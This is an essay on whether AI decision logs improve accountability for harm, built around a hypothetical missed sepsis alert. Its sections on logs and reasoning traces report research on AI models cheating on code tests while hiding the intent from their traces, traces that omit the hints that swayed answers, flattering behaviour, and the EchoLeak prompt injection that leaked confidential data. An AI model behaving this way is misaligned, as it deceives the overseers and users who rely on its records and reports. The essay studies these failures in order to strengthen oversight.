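# Whether AI decision logs improve accountability for harmful outcomes

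## The claim and the meaning of accountability

A decision log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what an AI system received, produced and did, and of what people did with its output. Hospitals, banks and public agencies use AI systems to score patients, advise customers and sort applications, and these systems can log every case they handle. When a decision leads to harm, an investigator can look up the entry, which often includes a number, such as a predicted risk of 20%, that appears to show how likely the harm looked at the time. A committee that made the same decision would have left some minutes and members who remember the discussion differently. Some people conclude that responsibility for harm is clearer when an AI system took part in a decision than when a committee made it alone.

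An early version of the claim comes from robotics. *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which it called "an essential part of establishing accountability and responsibility". For large language models, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a tamper-evident record (one that exposes later changes or deletions) linking technical events to the approvals behind them. Its reason is that, after an error, organisations often cannot reconstruct which version of a model was running or who approved its release. The plainest version of the claim is in a blog post, tianpan.co's *The Accountability Transfer Problem* (2026), which advises companies to log every human approval of a high-stakes AI recommendation with a name and a time. The post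 asserts that this turns the question of who is responsible into "a searchable log entry".

A bare entry of that kind would do little to support the claim that logs improve accountability. TechTarget's *AI decision trails are the new audit trail* distinguishes between an audit trail and a decision trail. An audit trail can show that a system made a recommendation and someone approved it. A decision trail also preserves the evidence available, what the reviewer saw and what the reviewer questioned. Only the decision trail could let an outsider judge the approval as well as learn when it happened.

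The most developed scholarly argument concerns discrimination. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that an employer's discrimination is hard to prove because the employer may lie or may not know the real reasons for a choice, since people often construct their reasons after they have chosen. With an algorithm, an investigator can change one feature of an applicant, run the decision again and see whether the result differs. The investigator can also inspect the training data, the goal that the developers set and each case in which a person overrode the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues say that a well-regulated process of this sort escapes the "haze of ambiguity" around human decisions. But developers would have to store every component and open it to examination, and without such safeguards they think that detecting discrimination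 could become harder than it is now. Their argument covers decisions that select people from a pool, where the evidence is a gap between groups, rather than harm in general. After a single death on a hospital ward, an investigator can rerun the risk score but cannot replay the events to see whether a different score would have changed the outcome.

Specialists in medical AI have drawn the opposite conclusion. The Guardian's *AI could make it harder to establish blame for medical failings* (2025) covered a report by experts who expect AI to make it harder to establish fault in medicine. One of them, Michelle Mello, who holds appointments in law and medicine at Stanford, thought courts were well equipped to resolve the legal issues, but expected this to take time and early rulings to be inconsistent. Derek Angus, the report's first author, told Health Tech World in *AI could bring healthcare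 liability challenges, experts warn* (2025) that when something seems to have gone wrong, people will "look around to blame someone".

### A sepsis alert that did not fire

A teaching case in Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* illustrates the disagreement. A hospital uses an AI tool to detect early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool scans 60 factors in each patient's electronic record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the predicted risk reaches 25%. Previously, nurses screened patients at the start of each shift, using observation and a simpler, less accurate risk calculator. One patient, recovering from surgery, has unusual baseline vital signs. He becomes septic, and the tool sends no alert. By the time the nurse notices his decline and calls a physician, he is severely ill, and he dies despite appropriate treatment.

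Mello asks whether the nurse should have watched the patient more closely, what the hospital had told its nurses about the tool's performance, and whether a developer is liable for a tool that works well for most patients but not for patients like this one. Suppose also that a hospital committee chose the tool from a vendor and accepted a threshold of 25% for raising alerts, and that the tool kept a log. For the hours before the nurse's call, the log contains scores that peak at 20%, no alert, and no action by the nurse.

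### Accountability as a relation

Whether that log improves accountability depends on what accountability means. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens observes that the word has become a label for almost any kind of good governance. He proposes a narrower meaning, in which accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, audit office, superior or journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens chooses "consequences" over "sanctions" to include bodies such as ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but still secure redress. Consequences need not follow in every case, but they must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

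On this account, the actor informs the forum, the forum questions the actor, and the forum then judges. A log contributes directly to the first stage. It can also sharpen the forum's questions and supply evidence for its judgement, but it cannot oblige the actor to answer. Similarly, Bovens does not treat transparency as accountability, because an organisation can publish information without any particular body scrutinising it. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), proponents of his framework likewise consider transparency and explainability necessary but not sufficient for algorithmic accountability.

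The sepsis death would concern several forums. A court would ask whether someone breached a legal duty, a nursing tribunal whether the nurse met professional standards, and the hospital's safety office whether its procedures worked. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Because the forums apply different criteria, they can reach different verdicts on the same conduct, and a log that satisfies the safety office may be of little use to the court.

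*The three year test*, an essay from the business school IMD, argues that only the author of a decision can answer for it, so people who delegate to an automated system can describe what the system did but "cannot answer for it". This claim is too strong for the hospital case, because the committee decided to adopt the tool at 25%, the nurse decided how far to rely on the absence of an alert, and both can give reasons for their choices. The claim does hold for the score of 20%, which no person chose.

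### Cause, culpability, liability and repair

The question of who was responsible for the patient's death combines several questions. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that separates being a cause of an event, having duties attached to a role, being legally liable and being morally responsible. People can agree on one of these and disagree about the rest.

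Causal responsibility means having made a difference to whether the harm happened, whether or not one is at fault. Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. A peak score of 20%, a threshold of 25%, a nurse who relied on alerts and a patient with odd baseline readings might together have sufficed for the delay in treatment. With a threshold of 15%, the alert would have fired and the set would no longer have sufficed, so the threshold was a cause and the committee that accepted it is causally responsible. The vendor's model and the surgery that disturbed the readings also pass the test, which is deliberately broad and includes people who did nothing wrong. Whether the delay also caused the patient's death depends on whether earlier treatment would have saved him.

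Culpability, or deserving blame, is narrower. According to Porter and colleagues, a person is culpable only if they were causally responsible for the outcome, had a real possibility of acting otherwise, could foresee the consequences, and failed to meet a moral duty or standard of care. A nurse whom the hospital had told to rely on the alerts may fail several of these conditions. A committee that had read a warning about post-surgical patients and ignored it would probably meet them all. In their view, the tool itself cannot be culpable because it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person.

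Liability is a legal duty to compensate or be punished, and it can exist without culpability. In negligence, the usual route in common-law countries, the injured party must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. Each element need only be more probable than not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* recounts the leading case on the standard of care, in which a farmer tried to reduce the risk of his hayrick catching fire, but made it worse and burned down a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but held him liable because the standard is what a reasonable person would have done. Under strict liability, the encyclopedia explains, someone who blasts with dynamite has a duty not to injure anyone at all, however careful the work. An employer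 can also be liable for an employee's negligence without being at fault itself.

A culpable party also escapes liability when nobody can prove the case. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Mello suggests that a poor, opaque model may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers struggle to show that the opaque model caused the harm.

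A duty to repair can remain when nobody is to blame. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) describes a young child who pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. Everyone expects the child's parents to apologise, check for injury and help clean up, although they did not pour the gravy. He also borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, but would be wrong to regard the death as a bystander might. Goetze calls this relation moral entanglement, in which a person's agency is mixed up with an event in a way that leaves the limits of that agency unclear. He extends it to the developers of autonomous systems. Because they choose the training data and decide when training is complete, they owe explanation and amends even when they are blameless. The argument does not establish how much anyone owes, and the duty weakens as the connection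 becomes more remote. This duty has a practical advantage for the patient's family, because the hospital and the vendor could start to explain and make amends before anyone had agreed on fault.

Porter and colleagues stress that causation is necessary but never sufficient for either liability or moral responsibility. A log could therefore fully establish what caused a harm and still leave open who deserves blame and who must pay.

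### The problem of many hands

The case against committees rests on what the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, so it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. In Bovens's account, committees draft decisions that then cross several desks, and members leave before the effects appear. He calls what remains a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

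Bovens describes four ways a forum can assign responsibility when many people contributed to a harm. After the sepsis death, a court could hold the hospital liable as a single body. The hospital's chief executive could take the blame for everyone below. A forum could hold any member of the committee answerable for the whole, which Bovens considers hard to square with modern ideas of guilt except in small collegiate bodies. Or it could judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens finds this last approach by far the most morally adequate, but it requires the forum to know who did what. A log is attractive because it could provide this knowledge with little effort.

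Thompson also defends individual responsibility, and in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) he answers the familiar excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. If the excuse works for one official, it works for all of them, and nobody is responsible. But he concedes that even after a forum has apportioned blame to everyone who erred, their errors may add up to much less than the damage. Part of the fault lies in how the organisation works, and Thompson would assign named overseers to find and correct such defects in advance. A better record of past actions may help those overseers, but it cannot close the gap between small errors and a large harm, because missing information does not cause that gap.

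AI systems do not remove the problem of many hands either, and Porter and colleagues regard AI as an exacerbated case of it. In one scenario that Ojewale and colleagues use to argue for audit trails, a vendor adapts a model to draft medical notes, a hospital committee approves it, and clinicians accept the drafts. Responsibility for the sepsis tool is divided in the same way. The tool's log begins after the committee has made its choice, so the reasons for accepting 25% are in the committee's minutes, if anyone recorded them.

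### The argument in six premises

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, for whom accountability involves establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct, and being able to sanction. The claim about decision logs holds only if the log helps with each of these four tasks, the right people have the log, and committees do worse. Each of these six premises is open to evidence. If one fails only in some settings, the claim becomes narrower but may still hold in others.

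1. The log truly shows what the system did and why. Missing inputs, undetected alterations or a wrongly recorded model version would count against the "what". The "why" fails if the stored explanation does not match the process that produced the output.

2. The logged probability shows whether the decision was reasonable when someone made it. This is false if the scores are badly calibrated, so that far more or far fewer than one in five of the patients scored at 20% develop sepsis. It is also false if an accurate 20% is compatible with both a sensible decision and a careless one.

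3. The log shows whose act or omission caused the harm. A direct test is to give investigators the logs of failures whose causes are already known, and to count how often they identify the right one. A low success rate would refute the premise, as would causes that regularly lie outside the log, such as short staffing on the ward.

4. Those owed an answer can obtain the log and rely on it. A few refusals would prove little. The premise fails if vendors and hospitals routinely withhold or delete logs, or if courts have good grounds to distrust them.

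5. A clearer record brings fairer consequences and fewer repeats. Evidence against fairness would be blame that settles on the person with the least control, or reviewers who judge the same record more harshly once they know that the patient died. Evidence on repeats would come from hospitals that investigate incidents thoroughly and go on harming patients at the same rate.

6. Committees do worse on these points. Ordinary committees that record votes and reasons, and whose members a forum can question, would count against this, as would logged AI decisions that leave just as many contributors unidentified. A fair test has to compare good logs with good minutes, and the logs that organisations actually keep with the minutes that they actually keep.

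## What an AI decision log records and what it leaves out

The first premise is that the log accurately shows what the system did and why. What the sepsis tool did is mostly simple to record, because each run takes in 60 factors and produces one score. Many newer systems are agents, language models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser, a database or an email account. An agent's log has to cover much more, so more can be missing from it.

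### The contents of a full log

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what investigators would need after an agent caused harm. They start with an activity log, which records everything that went into the agent and everything that came out. It holds:

- the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, and the user's own prompts;
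- outside information that the agent read, such as web pages and emails;
- the reasoning trace, which is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer or action;
- the agent's responses and actions, including each tool call and its result;
- the inputs and outputs of the surrounding software, which assembles prompts, filters content and passes on tool calls;
- timestamps, session identifiers, and identifiers for the model and each component.

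Ezell and colleagues want a log for each component because any of them can cause a failure. A coding agent may leave a bug in place because the surrounding software did not pass all the error messages to the model. An investigator who saw only the model's final answers might conclude that the model had ignored the errors.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts for a longer list of what to record for attacks on agents. It adds every read and write to the agent's memory, since an attacker can plant an instruction there long before it takes effect. It also calls for recording the chain of delegation back to the person or agent that started the task, and whether the agent used a person's permissions or its own. Without the delegation and permission records, an investigator may know exactly what an agent did but not on whose behalf.

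Investigators could use a log of this kind to answer questions that public information leaves open. In 2025 researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. According to Ezell and colleagues, the public advisories described what happened but omitted the details needed to show how and why the assistant complied. The logged email, intermediate prompts and outputs could have narrowed down the possible explanations.

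But such logs contain private data and are expensive to store, so companies delete them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. If a harm surfaces after a few months, the provider may therefore have no relevant log.

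### What investigators need from outside the log

Some causes of harm arise before the first log entry. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which had complete access to the system. The company suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined badly. A log of the flattering conversations would show the behaviour in detail but not contain the feedback data or training methods that produced it.

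Besides activity logs, Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep other evidence, including documentation of the training data and methods, evaluation results, and a change log for every new version. In severe cases, they think investigators may also need access to the model itself. Activity logs also omit some facts about tools. For example, screenshots of an agent's browser may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data policy in an earlier session.

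In the sepsis case, the log records a peak score of 20% and no alert. It does not record the share of post-surgical patients in the vendor's training data, the results of any tests on such patients, or the warnings the vendor gave the hospital. Whether the vendor is culpable depends largely on these facts.

The decision to deploy the tool is also missing, but an organisation could add it. In the audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose, each approval is recorded as an entry with the name of the person who decided, their reasons, the model version, any conditions and the supporting risk assessment. Waivers, which allow a departure from the usual controls, have a separate type of entry. With such a trail, the hospital committee's reasons for accepting a 25% threshold would be in the same record as the scores.

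No system can automatically generate the entries that record people's reasons. In the prototype that Ojewale and colleagues built, a person types the reasons in response to prompts. Their quality depends on the same people who would otherwise write the minutes, and a careless committee could enter "approved after review" in either the trail or the minutes. The trail does preserve the date, the name and the link to a particular model version, details that people often dispute or forget later.

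### How a log becomes tamper-evident

A log is useful as evidence only if the people it might embarrass cannot quietly change it. Most designs rely on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same string. A hash chain uses this to tie each entry to all the entries before it:

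1. When the sepsis tool logs its score at 02:00, the software joins the entry to a fixed starting value, computes the hash of the two together, and stores it as *h*₁.
2. At 02:15 the software joins the new entry to *h*₁ and computes *h*₂. In general, *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*), where *H* is the hash function.
3. An auditor later recomputes every hash from the beginning. Suppose someone has changed the 02:00 score from 20% to 8%, so that the missed alert looks less like a near thing. The recomputed *h*₁ no longer matches the stored one, and the auditor knows where the log first went wrong.

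In this simple version, anyone who can write to the log can change the 02:00 entry and recompute all the later hashes, and the forged chain will pass the check. One defence is a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key. Another is a digital signature, which the writer makes with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain against five kinds of tampering, including edited, deleted and reordered entries, with 100 trials of each. The check caught all 500. The attackers in these trials did not have the key, but the operator of an AI system often controls both the log and the key.

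*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-designed biology, reports this problem in its own log. An administrator could rewrite the log from any point and recompute the chain. An administrator could also delete the end of the log, and the remaining entries would still form a valid chain. If someone deleted everything in the sepsis log after 02:00, the tool would appear to have stopped running then. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the trail, but this holds only if the auditor knows from another source where the chain should end. The remedy is to regularly deposit the latest hash and the number of entries with an outside party. Any later rewrite of the entries covered by a deposit will then fail to match it.

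Privacy law sometimes lets people demand that an organisation erase their data, which seems to conflict with keeping a log that nobody may alter. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a way round this. The log's chain covers the decision and a hash of the content, while the content itself is encrypted and stored outside the chain. The operator can destroy the content and the chain still verifies. An investigator could then prove that the system had made a decision, and what it was, but could no longer examine the information behind it, which may be the part that matters for determining fault.

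### A verified log can be false or incomplete

A hash chain makes it possible to detect changes to an entry after the software writes it, but provides no evidence that the entry was true or that the software recorded everything that happened. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the harness, the software that runs an agent, calls tools on its behalf and writes the record of the run. They added a hash chain to one harness's records and then made the harness write false ones. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 false records passed the hash chain's verification.

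Records can also be misleading when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs with the unmodified software, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made, for this reason or a similar one, although every entry they did contain was true. Such gaps were uncommon overall. Dai and colleagues found 33 misleading records among 365 unaltered ones, nearly all of them from SWE-agent, and could detect them only because they had kept a separate log.

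Careful reading is a poor substitute for that separate log. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, choosing changes that were hard to spot even when compared with the original. One AI examiner identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Another identified 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

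A second, independent log worked much better. Dai and colleagues recorded the traffic between the harness and the model in a log kept outside the harness, then compared it with the harness's own log. In runs where they had fixed every rule in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. These were short coding tasks in a research environment, so the rates may not carry over to a hospital, but the method does not depend on the subject. Few organisations are likely to have such a log by default, since in all 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited, only the harness wrote the record.

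A single AI decision log cannot prove that it records everything the agent did, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains why no improvement to the log can change this. Suppose an agent sent two emails in a month, both with approval, and logged both. If it had also sent a third without approval and left it out, the log would be identical and its signatures would still verify. No method of reading the log can therefore establish that every email had approval.

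In Zhao's worked example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway's log lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that is not logged, its log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Comparing the two logs reveals the discrepancy but does not establish its cause.

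By contrast, a single email can disprove the firm's claim. The agent broke the policy if the gateway delivered the email, the agent's log confirms that the agent sent it, and a complete list of approvals has none that covers it. This holds even if other records are missing. It is therefore easier to prove a breach from logs than to prove that there was none. A hospital that relies on its log to show that it did nothing wrong needs better records than a family that relies on the same log to show one specific failure.

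In the sepsis case, the tool's log contains no alert. This is evidence that the tool never raised one only if it could not have done so without logging it. The hospital may already have a second record, since a paging system usually keeps its own list of the messages it delivered. If neither record contains an alert, the investigator can be fairly confident that none reached the nurse.

### Running the decision again

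An investigator who doubts a log may want to rerun the system on the same inputs and check whether the output matches. Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that algorithms make discrimination easier to prove also depends on such reruns. They are usually possible for a tool like the sepsis alert, because an ordinary statistical model gives the same score for the same inputs. But the vendor must have kept the exact version, and the log must contain the 60 factors as they stood at the time. If the log holds only the score, the investigator would have to take the factors from the patient's record, where staff may since have added late test results or corrected mistakes.

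Language models are harder to rerun because they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally choose each token at random, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choices are. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. A number called a seed fixes the sequence of random choices. Ezell and colleagues therefore want incident reports to include the model version, temperature and seed.

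Rerunning a logged prompt often does not reproduce the original output. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a large open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

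An AI model can give different answers to the same prompt because computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. A server processes requests from many customers in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference determines which one the model outputs, and every later token depends on that choice. The answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was, which a customer's log does not record. Horace He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The change slowed the model, which gives providers a commercial reason not to adopt it.

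Hosted models, which run on the provider's computers, present further obstacles. The provider may have changed or withdrawn the version in question, and the web pages and databases that an agent consulted may have changed too. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers give investigators secure access to the same version in the same software environment.

A language model can give different outputs for the same input, so a rerun that doesn't match the log is weak evidence that the log is false. This randomness also complicates tests for discrimination. If an investigator changes an applicant's sex and the model's recommendation changes, the cause may be the applicant's sex or chance. The investigator has to run both versions of the application many times and compare how often the model recommends each. This comparison doesn't show why the system made the original decision, but a deployer's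 fault may depend more on how often the system would make such decisions than on why it made that one.

### Whether a reasoning trace gives the real reason

The second half of the premise concerns why the system acted as it did. The sepsis tool gives no reasons, but an investigator can change one factor at a time and see how the score changes. A language model does produce text that looks like reasons. In the companion report to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) advise developers to log reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. A trace helps explain a harm only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the output.

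Researchers usually test whether a model's reasoning trace reveals what influenced its answer by planting a cue that sways the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. In the classic experiment, published in 2023 as *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a cue that favoured one option. In one version, the correct answer to every example in the prompt was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. When the cue favoured a wrong option, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers, and one of the 426 such explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the cue.

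Those models did not have the long reasoning phase that developers have since trained into their systems. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues, tested two models that had one. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, using six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. They counted only the cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in six environments that rewarded it for following a hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to do so on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six environments it mentioned the hint in its reasoning trace less than 2% of the time.

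Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same problem in ordinary questions, without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, also from 2025, they asked models whether one thing was bigger or older than another, then asked the reverse. Some models answered yes to both or no to both and gave a coherent argument each time, so at least one argument could not have been the real basis for the answer. GPT-4o mini did this on 13% of the question pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7%. The rate was only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning phase switched on, although that model often failed to mention planted hints.

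METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave a more favourable view of reasoning traces in 2025 in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. When METR made the hints so complex that the models had to work through them in text, the traces almost always showed that the models had used them. On this view, a trace is fairly good evidence about a long calculation or a plan with many steps, but poor evidence about a quick judgement that a small cue could tip. Many of the decisions that people want logged, such as whether to shortlist an applicant, are closer to the quick judgement.

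METR's reassurance also depends on models needing to write out their reasoning. If a model can do a long calculation without writing it out, its trace may leave out the steps that mattered, just as it can leave out a simple hint. An investigator would therefore need to know whether the model could have done the task without writing anything down.

Training can also make a trace less informative. Ezell and colleagues describe experiments in which an OpenAI agent planned, in its trace, to cheat on a test of its code. When the researchers strongly penalised such thoughts, the thoughts could disappear from the trace while the agent continued to cheat. An investigator who finds no sign of misconduct in a trace would therefore need to know how the developer trained the model, which the log does not record.

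Investigators should also treat an agent's final report to its user with caution. If a missing file blocked part of the work, for example, a full log should show the failed attempt to open it among the tool calls, even if the report leaves it out. Investigators should generally trust the record of actions over the model's account of them.

The experiments also suggest how far investigators can rely on a trace. If a trace mentions a patient's age as a reason to delay treatment, investigators have good grounds to check whether age affected the decision. If it doesn't mention age, they have learned little, and have to test the influence of age by changing it and running the model repeatedly.

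### What EU law requires, and from when

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must record the times of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

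Article 19, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The appliedAI Institute explains that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Article 18 requires providers to keep their technical documentation for ten years. A family that starts asking questions a year after a death might therefore obtain the tool's documentation but find that the log has been deleted.

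Pustozerova and colleagues add that six months may pass before anyone notices a slow attack on an agent, and that the Act prescribes no fields for tool calls, memory or delegation. Zhao objects that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. A system could satisfy the article's wording while writing the only log itself, but Dai and colleagues found that outsiders could not check a log kept this way.

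None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to delay them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, credit and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, listed in Annex I. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). According to Zhao, an international and a European standard for AI logging were both still awaiting final approval in September.

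Several papers from 2026 nevertheless describe the logging duty as if it were already in force. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), which appeared in September, describes it in the present tense and gives no date. Ojewale and colleagues did the same in January, months before even the original date. The confusion may come partly from the Act's general start date, which remained 2 August 2026 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). Pustozerova and colleagues give the new dates for logging correctly, but say that the duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems has applied since August. The practical reach of the reporting duty is unclear for now, because the EU also postponed the rules that define a high-risk system.

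The delay will last longer for systems already in use. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the Act's high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A sepsis tool that needs outside certification as a medical device would fall under Annex I. If a vendor launched it in Europe in 2027 and left the design unchanged, a private hospital could still be using it in the 2030s with no duty under the AI Act to keep a log. Unless medical or other law required one, the hospital would have only the log it had negotiated with the vendor.

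## Judging a single decision by its logged probability

Suppose the hospital kept the sepsis log and can show that nobody altered it. The score peaked at 20%, below the 25% threshold, so the tool sent no alert. The hospital can argue that the patient's risk was too low to justify an alert, while the family can argue that one in five is a high risk of a deadly condition. Both sides treat 20% as the patient's actual risk and assume that this number is enough to judge the decision.

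### What a logged 20% means

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a tool is calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients it scores at 20% develop sepsis, and the same holds for every other score. Calibration differs from discrimination, which is the ability to give higher scores to patients who will develop sepsis than to those who won't. If a vendor halved every score, the tool would still rank patients in the same order, but its scores would no longer match the frequencies.

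Some tools produce scores that rank patients but are not probabilities. The Epic Sepsis Model, from a large American supplier of health records software, closely resembles the tool in the case. Its second version computes a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for initial evaluation. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, point out that the score is not an absolute probability. They studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area, where staff did not see the model's scores. Of the stays flagged at 25 or above, 14.5% involved sepsis. In an hour-by-hour analysis of the stays, sepsis followed within eight hours for 4% of flags. To check a logged probability of 20%, a reviewer therefore needs to know which event it refers to and over what period.

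The same score can also mean different things in different hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems, each of which had tuned the same Epic model to its own patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have needed an alert threshold of 14, while the other three systems would have needed thresholds of 29, 35 and 37. At those thresholds, a patient whose score peaked at 20 would have triggered an alert only in Michigan.

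Even a model designed to give probabilities can lose its calibration in a new setting. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a tool for family doctors. When the tool's developers tested it on patients at a Dutch teaching hospital, sepsis was 1.4 to 1.5 times as common as the tool predicted. With an error of that size, a logged 20% would mean a risk of at least 28%, which is above the hospital's threshold.

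Good calibration overall can hide poor calibration for one group. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 patients at 20% and 200 of them become septic, so the score is accurate for the group as a whole. If 100 of the patients have just had surgery and 40 of those become septic, the risk is 40% after surgery and about 18% for everyone else. The patient who died had unusual readings after an operation, so the figure for patients like him matters more than the overall one. Wong and colleagues think that the Epic model is probably better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive at hospital than sepsis that develops there.

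### The confidence that a language model states

When the system is a language model, the logged probability may be a confidence level that the model stated when prompted. On short exam questions, the better models' stated confidence matches their accuracy fairly well. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical multiple-choice questions. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13 for GPT-4o. Averaged across the models, the gap was 4 points for questions about skin and 14 for questions about social and preventive medicine.

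*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found larger differences. It used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability of being right and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the measure rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% gives a score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105. Five models did worse than guessing. The worst score, 0.367, came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the more recent models.

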